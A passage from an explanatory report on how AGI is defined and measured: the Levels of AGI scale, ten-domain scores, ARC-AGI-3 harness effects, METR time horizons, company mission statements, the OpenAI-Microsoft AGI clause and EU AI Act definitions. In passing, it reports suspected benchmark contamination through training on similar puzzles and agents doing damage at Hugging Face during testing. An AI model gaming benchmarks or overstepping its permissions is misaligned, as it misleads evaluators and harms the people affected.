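Morris and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind that included Legg, took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They grade performance against people and treat generality as a separate question with two answers, narrow and general. By "general" they mean able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They filled the table with examples from 2023:

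| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
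| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues placed AlphaFold at the top of their scale for narrow AI and ChatGPT near the bottom of their scale for general AI, so a law that referred only to "advanced" AI would leave unclear which of them it covered. They rate systems by capability, not deployment, so a company could not lower a model's level by keeping it in-house.

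The table is harder to apply to the models of late 2026. A level in the general column requires meeting the standard on most tasks in a wide range, but Morris and colleagues did not fix the list of tasks. They thought it would have to be a "living" benchmark that people keep extending. A current model might be above the 99th percentile in mathematics and below the 50th at planning a research programme. It could be rated Competent or Expert depending on how many tasks of each kind are on the list. The rating also depends on the comparison group, because outperforming half of all adults who can program is much easier than outperforming half of all professional programmers.

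Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how a person and a system share the work:

1. As a tool, the AI handles minor sub-tasks and the person controls everything else, as with a grammar checker.
2. As a consultant, it does something substantial but only when asked, such as summarising a set of documents.
3. As a collaborator, it works with the person as an equal, and they coordinate goals and tasks.
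4. As an expert, it leads and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks.
5. As an agent, it works with full autonomy.

There is also a level 0, at which a person does everything. Morris and colleagues think that greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but that nobody has to use them. A highly capable model can still work as a consultant if its users prefer that, so the autonomy level depends on the particular deployment.

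### A score over ten domains

Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI with at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and at least as much skill in each. This is a lower standard than Aguirre's full AGI, which must match top experts at essentially everything.

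Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten broad domains on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The researchers gave each domain 10 points and adapted the kinds of questions that psychologists ask people. One general-knowledge question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. To test long-term memory storage, an examiner might ask a system to recall an address mentioned earlier in the day. A system that masters every domain scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI.

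| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most of its 30 points in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness with "capability contortions". For instance, a developer can feed a project's whole history into a model each time it answers, which resembles memory but becomes expensive and unreliable over weeks of work.

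The test is a specification that people grade by hand, so different graders can reach different totals for the same model. Having no fixed set of questions makes it hard to cheat by training on them, but the varying totals would be awkward in court. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, finds that the theory fixes the domains but leaves important choices to whoever applies it, including the weights, how to adapt human tests, how to treat memory and how to combine the scores. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a good performance counts when a person has to prompt for it, and that it excludes autonomous agency. A system could therefore score 100 per cent without ever starting a task by itself.

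### How the method of adding up changes the result

The ten-domain score is an ordinary average, so strength in one domain can offset weakness in another. Suppose a law treats a system as AGI if it scores at least 75 out of 100, and consider two hypothetical systems. System A scores 100 in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; 95 in reasoning and speed; 90 in working memory, retrieval and vision; 85 in hearing; and 5 in long-term memory storage. System B scores 75 in every domain.

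| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 85, passes | 75, passes |
| Geometric mean | 70, fails | 75, passes |
| Weakest domain | 5, fails | 75, passes |

The average is the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so one very low score pulls it down. The third method uses only the lowest score. The same scores put System A well ahead of System B on the first method and behind it on the other two.

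The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If System A's memory score rises from 5 to 11, its average rises only from 85 to 85.6, but its geometric mean rises from 70 to about 76. System A would then pass, even though it still can remember almost nothing new.

Fourati (2025) makes this argument about GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the weakest score. Fourati calculates the score at every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent by this method and 58 per cent by the ordinary average (one point above the total in the table), while GPT-4 falls from 27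 per cent to 7.

Fourati's figures depend heavily on small technical decisions. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Fourati reports 16 per cent because he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. A floor of 1 per cent would have given about 39 per cent. The same problem occurs within each domain. GPT-5 gets 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning with an ordinary average, but 19 per cent with a weighted geometric mean and 5 per cent with an unweighted one, because it scored zero on one component, adapting to unstated rules.

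Fourati supports his stricter measure by pointing out that 24 per cent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales need not agree. His main argument is stronger, because someone who can't form new memories is severely impaired however much they know. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

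The right method for a drafter depends on which mistake would be worse. If a company wants to advertise that its system can replace a professional, a weakest-domain test is sensible, because one serious gap could ruin the work. But the same test could fail badly in a law meant to catch dangerous systems. A sufficiently detailed version would exempt a model that could break into power grids but scored zero for musical judgment, and a developer could keep any model exempt by leaving one ability undeveloped. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI" as separate categories that could arrive before AGI, which is a good reason to keep such dangers out of a general score.

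### ARC-AGI-3 and the question of what is being tested

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, applies Chollet's idea to simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so the games depend only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

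The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March. By September, OpenAI's Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

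The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the game history when that history gets too long. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. In the adapter, it also used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels.

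OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness and 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and summaries. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its complaint is reasonable. Nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing most of their memory after each turn, and OpenAI uses both settings in its products.

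ARC Prize's case for the Standard harness is also reasonable. A common set-up allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. People did confuse the two tests. A widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the comparison and admits that TNW had published it too.

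The scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are both correct, but they measure different things. The first is closer to a measurement of the model, although even a minimal harness affects the result. The second measures a product made from the model and other software. A rule about dangerous abilities should use the strongest set-up that someone could readily assemble, because an attacker would use it. A rule that sorts many companies' models into classes needs a common set-up, or each company will report whichever score suits it. That rule would also have to fix the amount of reasoning, since Astra's score in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with that setting.

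It is less clear that Astra's result shows human-level learning in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize counts actions from the model's first contact with a game, but not the thinking between moves or anything the model learned in training. The test therefore relies on the games being unlike anything in the training data. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this condition can fail if a developer has a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles without being told the code.

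ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real work. The foundation also intends to replace each benchmark as AI improves, to measure whatever gap remains. This makes sense for research but would be a problem in a statute, because a fixed reference to ARC-AGI-3 would have gone from covering no systems to covering one within six months. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release. A legislature would do better to define the property in the statute and let a regulator update the tests.

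### METR's time horizon as a measure of autonomy

Games with simple controls reveal little about whether a system can do a week's work unsupervised. METR tries to measure this with its time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The agent itself may take much more or less time than a person would.

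Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, half of those that take four hours and 10 per cent of those that take 64 hours. Its 50 per cent horizon is four hours, but on the same curve its 80 per cent horizon is about 42 minutes. If a law referred to systems that can do "four hours of human work" without giving a success rate, lawyers could argue about whether it applied to this agent.

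The method needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, because otherwise the data don't show where the curve comes down. By early 2026, the best models were completing most of METR's set. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had failed too few tasks. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. METR would have to pay for 200 hours of skilled work to time five experts on a 40-hour task, and this would produce a single data point.

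METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and estimated how long they would take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year. However, estimated human times are less certain than measured ones, and the leading models' results depend on the tasks with estimated times.

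The update also included work that a computer can't mark, and the models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics, where software can check each answer, but have no equally easy way to check whether a research idea is good.

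This supports an older criticism of the time horizon by Witkin, whose *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's original tasks were too artificial to reveal much about real jobs. METR had acknowledged several of the differences he lists. A computer could score every task, no other agents were involved, resources were rarely scarce and few mistakes had lasting consequences. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. These are good reasons not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. But he goes too far in saying that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about AI's likely effects, since an agent that can complete long, well-specified software tasks could already do a lot of good or harm.

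Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work, and finds that the models manage much shorter tasks in that work. The length of the real tasks that models completed at an 80 per cent success rate at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The comparison is useful because real work includes the vague instructions and awkward dependencies that benchmarks leave out. But employees choose which jobs to give a model, and if they give it harder ones as it improves, progress will look slower than it is. A cautious regulator could treat the benchmark as evidence of what an agent can do under good conditions and the company records as evidence of what it reliably does now.

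Even a perfect time horizon would measure only one part of autonomy, the ability to work without help, and not how much freedom people have given the system. A model with a one-week horizon is a consultant on Morris and colleagues' scale if it answers questions in a chat window, and an agent if a company gives it a budget, an email account and permission to act without approval. A test can establish the model's ability before release, but to determine its freedom to act, a regulator has to look at each deployment, including which accounts and tools the system can use and which actions need a person's consent.

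## What AI companies say they are building

Several AI companies say they are building AGI or superintelligence. Because the available tests disagree so much, a company can usually find one that supports its claim. Anyone who wants to borrow a company's definition, or hold the company to it, should ask four questions:

1. Which of the three properties (capability, generality and autonomy) does the goal include?
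2. What evidence would show that the company had reached it?
3. Who decides whether the evidence is good enough?
4. What follows from that decision?

The last two questions matter most when money or legal duties depend on the answers, as they did for almost seven years between OpenAI and Microsoft.

### OpenAI's two goals

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes all three properties. Outperforming people requires capability, doing so at most work requires generality, and "highly autonomous" excludes even a very capable assistant if it needs a new instruction at every step.

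OpenAI doesn't explain how to measure "most", so it is harder to say what evidence would be enough. Suppose AI systems outperformed people in office jobs that account for 60 per cent of a country's wages but 40 per cent of its working hours. They would outperform people at most work if it is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. The Charter also has no exception for physical work, so on a strict reading the systems might have to outperform plumbers and nurses as well as programmers.

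The Charter doesn't specify who decides when OpenAI has reached AGI. It does include an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Keeping this promise could require OpenAI to give up a lot, but OpenAI would judge both the project's values and its chances, so a competitor could not force it to act.

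It is also unclear whether the promise still holds. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that focus more on the present, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). An unsigned blog post, Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), says that the new document leaves out the promise and mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

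OpenAI has also used a looser definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. A system that only answered questions could meet this definition without meeting the Charter's.

OpenAI's second goal, which Altman announced in October 2025, is more specific. The company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said it might completely fail to do so. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this as a system that can carry out larger research projects by itself. The system would need high capability and autonomy in only one occupation, so it could meet the goal without being AGI under the Charter. The goal is also easier to test than AGI, because experts can judge a finished project. But OpenAI chooses the projects and holds the results, so outsiders would largely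 have to rely on the company's own account. A regulator might care more about this goal than about AGI because, as Good argued in 1965, a machine that can do AI research can help to build better machines.

### What other companies say

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers "AGI" imprecise and prefers "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. The company could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Anthropic used much the same description in its March 2025 advice to the US government, and said it expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027.

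This is the most detailed of the companies' definitions, and the only one to include speed and the number of copies, which affect how much a system can do. A regulator could check several parts of it, such as how long the model works unaided. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is less useful, because people win the prize for particular discoveries, not for a measured level of ability. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, classes Anthropic's definition as one based on faster research. If that reading is right, the evidence that a system meets it would be a clear increase in the rate of discovery, which could take years to confirm.

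Google DeepMind has aimed to build general AI since Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In April 2025 the company described AGI as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Hassabis usually sets a higher standard, a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and has suggested asking whether it could have discovered general relativity from what Einstein knew. Almost nobody could pass that test, and a system could match most people at most tasks without passing it. The company has worked more on measurement than its competitors have. In addition to defining levels of AGI, it divides AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for testing, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). These measures cover capability and generality, while DeepMind's researchers treat autonomy as a choice about deployment.

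Meta's goal is "personal superintelligence". In a July 2025 letter, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that everyone should have a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally. The letter is about who should have superintelligence, and it gives no level of performance, range of tasks or test that would define the term. Meta could therefore apply it to a good assistant in a pair of smart glasses.

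Microsoft AI, which Suleyman now leads, comes closest to describing a bounded system. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that its systems would work within limits and "tend towards the domain specific", and he rejected an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. That describes very capable AI with limited generality and autonomy, roughly what Aguirre calls Tool AI. But one of Suleyman's three examples is an AI companion that helps everyone to learn, work and feel supported, which is a general-purpose role.

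His medical example raises a different problem, because a drafter who wanted to favour Microsoft's approach would have to say whether the limit applies to the product or to the model. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system had solved about 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, while a group of doctors averaged 20 per cent without colleagues or reference books. In its best configuration the system ran on o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, so it had a bounded purpose without a bounded capability, like the bank's chatbot.

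Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after he left OpenAI. The company announced that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, but did not define the term. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever described a system that could learn to do any job, rather than one that already knew how to do every job. This description resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence. The abilities of such a system at release would reveal little about what it could do a year later.

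Chinese companies use the same vocabulary. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, set out a route to "artificial superintelligence" in September 2025. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point. He described three stages in which AI learns from people, then acts to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them, but he did not say how to measure these stages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. 虎嗅网's article argues that Chinese developers have caught up quickly but took no part in defining AGI. These statements fit that view, since both men used existing terms without proposing a way to tell when AGI or superintelligence has been achieved.

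| Goal | Properties included | What would show it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AGI | All three | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not specified in the Charter | Benefits for everyone; help for a rival that gets close first |
| OpenAI, automated researcher | Capability and autonomy in one field | Large research projects finished without help | OpenAI | Not specified |
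| Anthropic, powerful AI | All three | Top expert work in most fields over days or weeks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, AGI | Capability and generality | Human-level results over a wide range of cognitive tests | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta, personal superintelligence | High capability implied | No test | Not specified | Access for everyone |
| Microsoft AI, humanist superintelligence | High capability, with limits on the other two | Results in fields such as medicine | Not specified | Not specified |
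| Safe Superintelligence | High capability and broad learning | No test | Not specified | Release of its product |
| Alibaba, artificial superintelligence | All three, plus self-improvement | Three stages without measurements | Not specified | Not specified |

These gaps are normal in mission statements, which companies write to attract staff and investors. The gaps become a problem when someone copies the wording into a legally binding document.

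### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that "pre-AGI" meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI wanted this limit because its mission promised AGI to all of humanity, and it did not want one investor to own the rights to it.

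OpenAI later stated on its website that its own board would determine when it had reached AGI, using the Charter's definition. TechRadar likewise describes the original clause as vague and says that only OpenAI could trigger it. OpenAI could therefore end much of Microsoft's benefit from the contract by deciding that it had reached AGI, a term with no agreed test. OpenAI had an interest in making that decision early, and Microsoft had an interest in disputing it.

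The companies seem to have noticed the difficulty. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The test made commercial sense because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time. Under the agreement, Microsoft would not lose its rights until OpenAI had systems capable of paying the early investors in full.

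The profit test was an odd definition of AGI, though, because it included none of the three properties. A narrow system that chose advertisements could in principle make $100 billion, while a machine that matched people at every task might not, if rivals sold similar machines cheaply. The test also wasn't completely objective, because someone still had to decide whether a system was able to generate profits it had not yet made.

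The next version came with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The main terms were:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, as would the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to give other software access to OpenAI's models.
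- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

The panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone, and the fourth term meant that Microsoft would no longer lose everything at once. But a lot of money still depended on a yes-or-no finding. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20 per cent. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $40 billion, a finding one year earlier or later would be worth about $8 billion. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel, what definition its members would apply or how sure they would have to be.

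The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and nine days later Suleyman announced his superintelligence team. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the models would be subject to compute thresholds set well above the size of the leading systems of the time. Regulators also use compute as a measurable proxy for capability.

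On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. They replaced the arrangement on 27 April. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September when he told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

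OpenAI and Microsoft tried three approaches to defining AGI in their contract and then gave up, but this doesn't show that such a definition is impossible. OpenAI presented the change as a way to make the partnership simpler and more predictable, and both companies had other commercial reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. They could also replace a finding about AGI with a date and a cap because they were only dividing money. A legislature worried about a dangerous system can't do the same, because the danger won't arrive on a date fixed in advance. A statute that makes duties depend on AGI needs the parts that were missing from the contract: a published definition, a named decision-maker with access to the evidence, and consequences that increase by degrees, so that less depends on a single finding.

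### Whether Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended. At the briefing, Brockman said that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

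Brockman's claim is plausible under the definition of AGI he had used earlier in the year. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he estimated that OpenAI was 70 to 80 per cent of the way there, and expected AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, although with uneven results. This definition excludes physical work and does not require AI to outperform people.

To claim AGI under the stricter definition in its Charter, OpenAI would have to show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work with little direction. The published results don't show this. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists scores of 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating multi-step workflows. These are large achievements, but the percentage of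 tasks completed doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

OpenAI has a more suitable test, called GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches notes that the launch materials did not include a GDPval result, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) found that OpenAI had still reported none on 28 October. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly. However, TNW reports that in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark weighted by economic value, but better on long pieces of office work. Even a high GDPval score wouldn't show whether Astra can work autonomously, because the tasks are single assignments and not jobs that last for months. 虎嗅网 describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without much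 thought and lost $62,000 in four months.

ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied OpenAI's most striking score, refused to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so it must withhold the name as long as anyone can find a skill that people learn faster, however valuable the system is to employers. One clear failure is therefore enough to rule out AGI, but no single test can confirm it. This is reasonable for scientists, but a company bound by such a definition could never be certain of having met it.

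Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, also rejected the label. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He pointed to ten tasks from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage bet that AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus later estimated Astra might manage one or two, and adds that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard.

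Marcus and Brundage fixed the list long before Astra existed, so neither side could choose the tasks to suit the result. But almost nobody could do several of the tasks, and if failing most of them shows that a system lacks general intelligence, then most people lack it too. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a better definition in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They define AGI as robust, flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and object that economic definitions weaken the original idea. The historical part of that argument is doubtful, because Gubrud's test in 1997 was whether machines could replace people at work, which is closer to OpenAI's Charter than to a theory of flexible thinking. Their definition is still useful because it commits them to looking at how a system fails as well as how often it succeeds.

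Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train Astra, announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had given a very modest definition earlier in the year. R&D World reports that he counted as AGI an agent that created a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. A system could therefore meet his definition and still be unable to run a large business.

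Huang and Marcus could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because Huang is asking about a single profitable product and Marcus about reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. So 虎嗅网 is wrong to conclude from the disagreement that AGI has not arrived. Its argument assumes that a real AGI would end the debate. There may also never be an obvious moment of arrival. 吴 cites Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, who expects AGI to blend into existing economic growth so smoothly that nobody can find the turning point afterwards.

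Business Today reports that Brockman shared Huang's announcement and added that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. Under the October 2025 agreement, the choice between those three models could have decided when OpenAI stopped sharing its revenue and when Microsoft lost its exclusive rights. By September 2026, no payment depended on that choice.

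## Writing the distinction into law

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop AGI from their contract once the term became inconvenient. A legislature that wants to treat general systems differently from bounded ones has to find words that a court can apply, and drafters have tried several ways of doing so. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, sort legal definitions by what brings a system within the law:

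- a written description that the system fits
- a number that it exceeds, such as an amount of training compute
- the kind of content it produces, such as text or images
- the setting in which someone uses it
- a formal decision by a public authority that the law covers it

One law can use several of these techniques. Recent proposals to ban superintelligence add others, including comparisons with people and lists of abilities that might appear before superintelligence does.

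### The EU's description of a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known definition in force. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems. The article mentions training by self-supervision, in which a model learns from unlabelled material, for instance by predicting the next piece of text. This is only a typical case, so a developer can't escape the definition by training a general model another way.

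The word "competently" partly answers Rehak's objection, because a model that responds to every request but mostly with nonsense would not qualify. The definition also applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company cannot turn a general model into a bounded one by selling it for a single job. Relins and Birks similarly argued that the category should depend on the model.

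The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI system, in Article 3(66), as a system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. Duties for a model fall on its developer, while duties for a system can apply to a company that builds the model into a product or uses the product at work. For example, if a recruitment firm sells software that runs on a general-purpose model but can only rank job applicants, the model's developer has duties because the model is general, and the firm has duties because the software's intended purpose is sensitive.

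Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that keeps a model in its laboratory may therefore have no obligations for it under this part of the Act, even if agents running on it do damage during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The article also sets no minimum number of tasks and no test of competence. The Act's preamble is a little more specific. It treats a model with at least a billion weights, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as showing significant generality.

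### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission enforces the rules on these models, and in July 2025 it published guidelines to make the definition easier to apply. The guidelines give two signs that a model is general-purpose: its training took more than 10^23 operations, and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text or video from text. The Commission considers 10^23 operations roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion weights on a lot of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so such a model would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens.

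The list of outputs is a stand-in for generality. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so it is useful for far more tasks than a model that only outputs temperatures. Because the stand-in can fail, the guidelines let the Act's description override it. They exclude a model that shows both signs but, unusually, lacks generality, and include one that is general despite lacking a sign.

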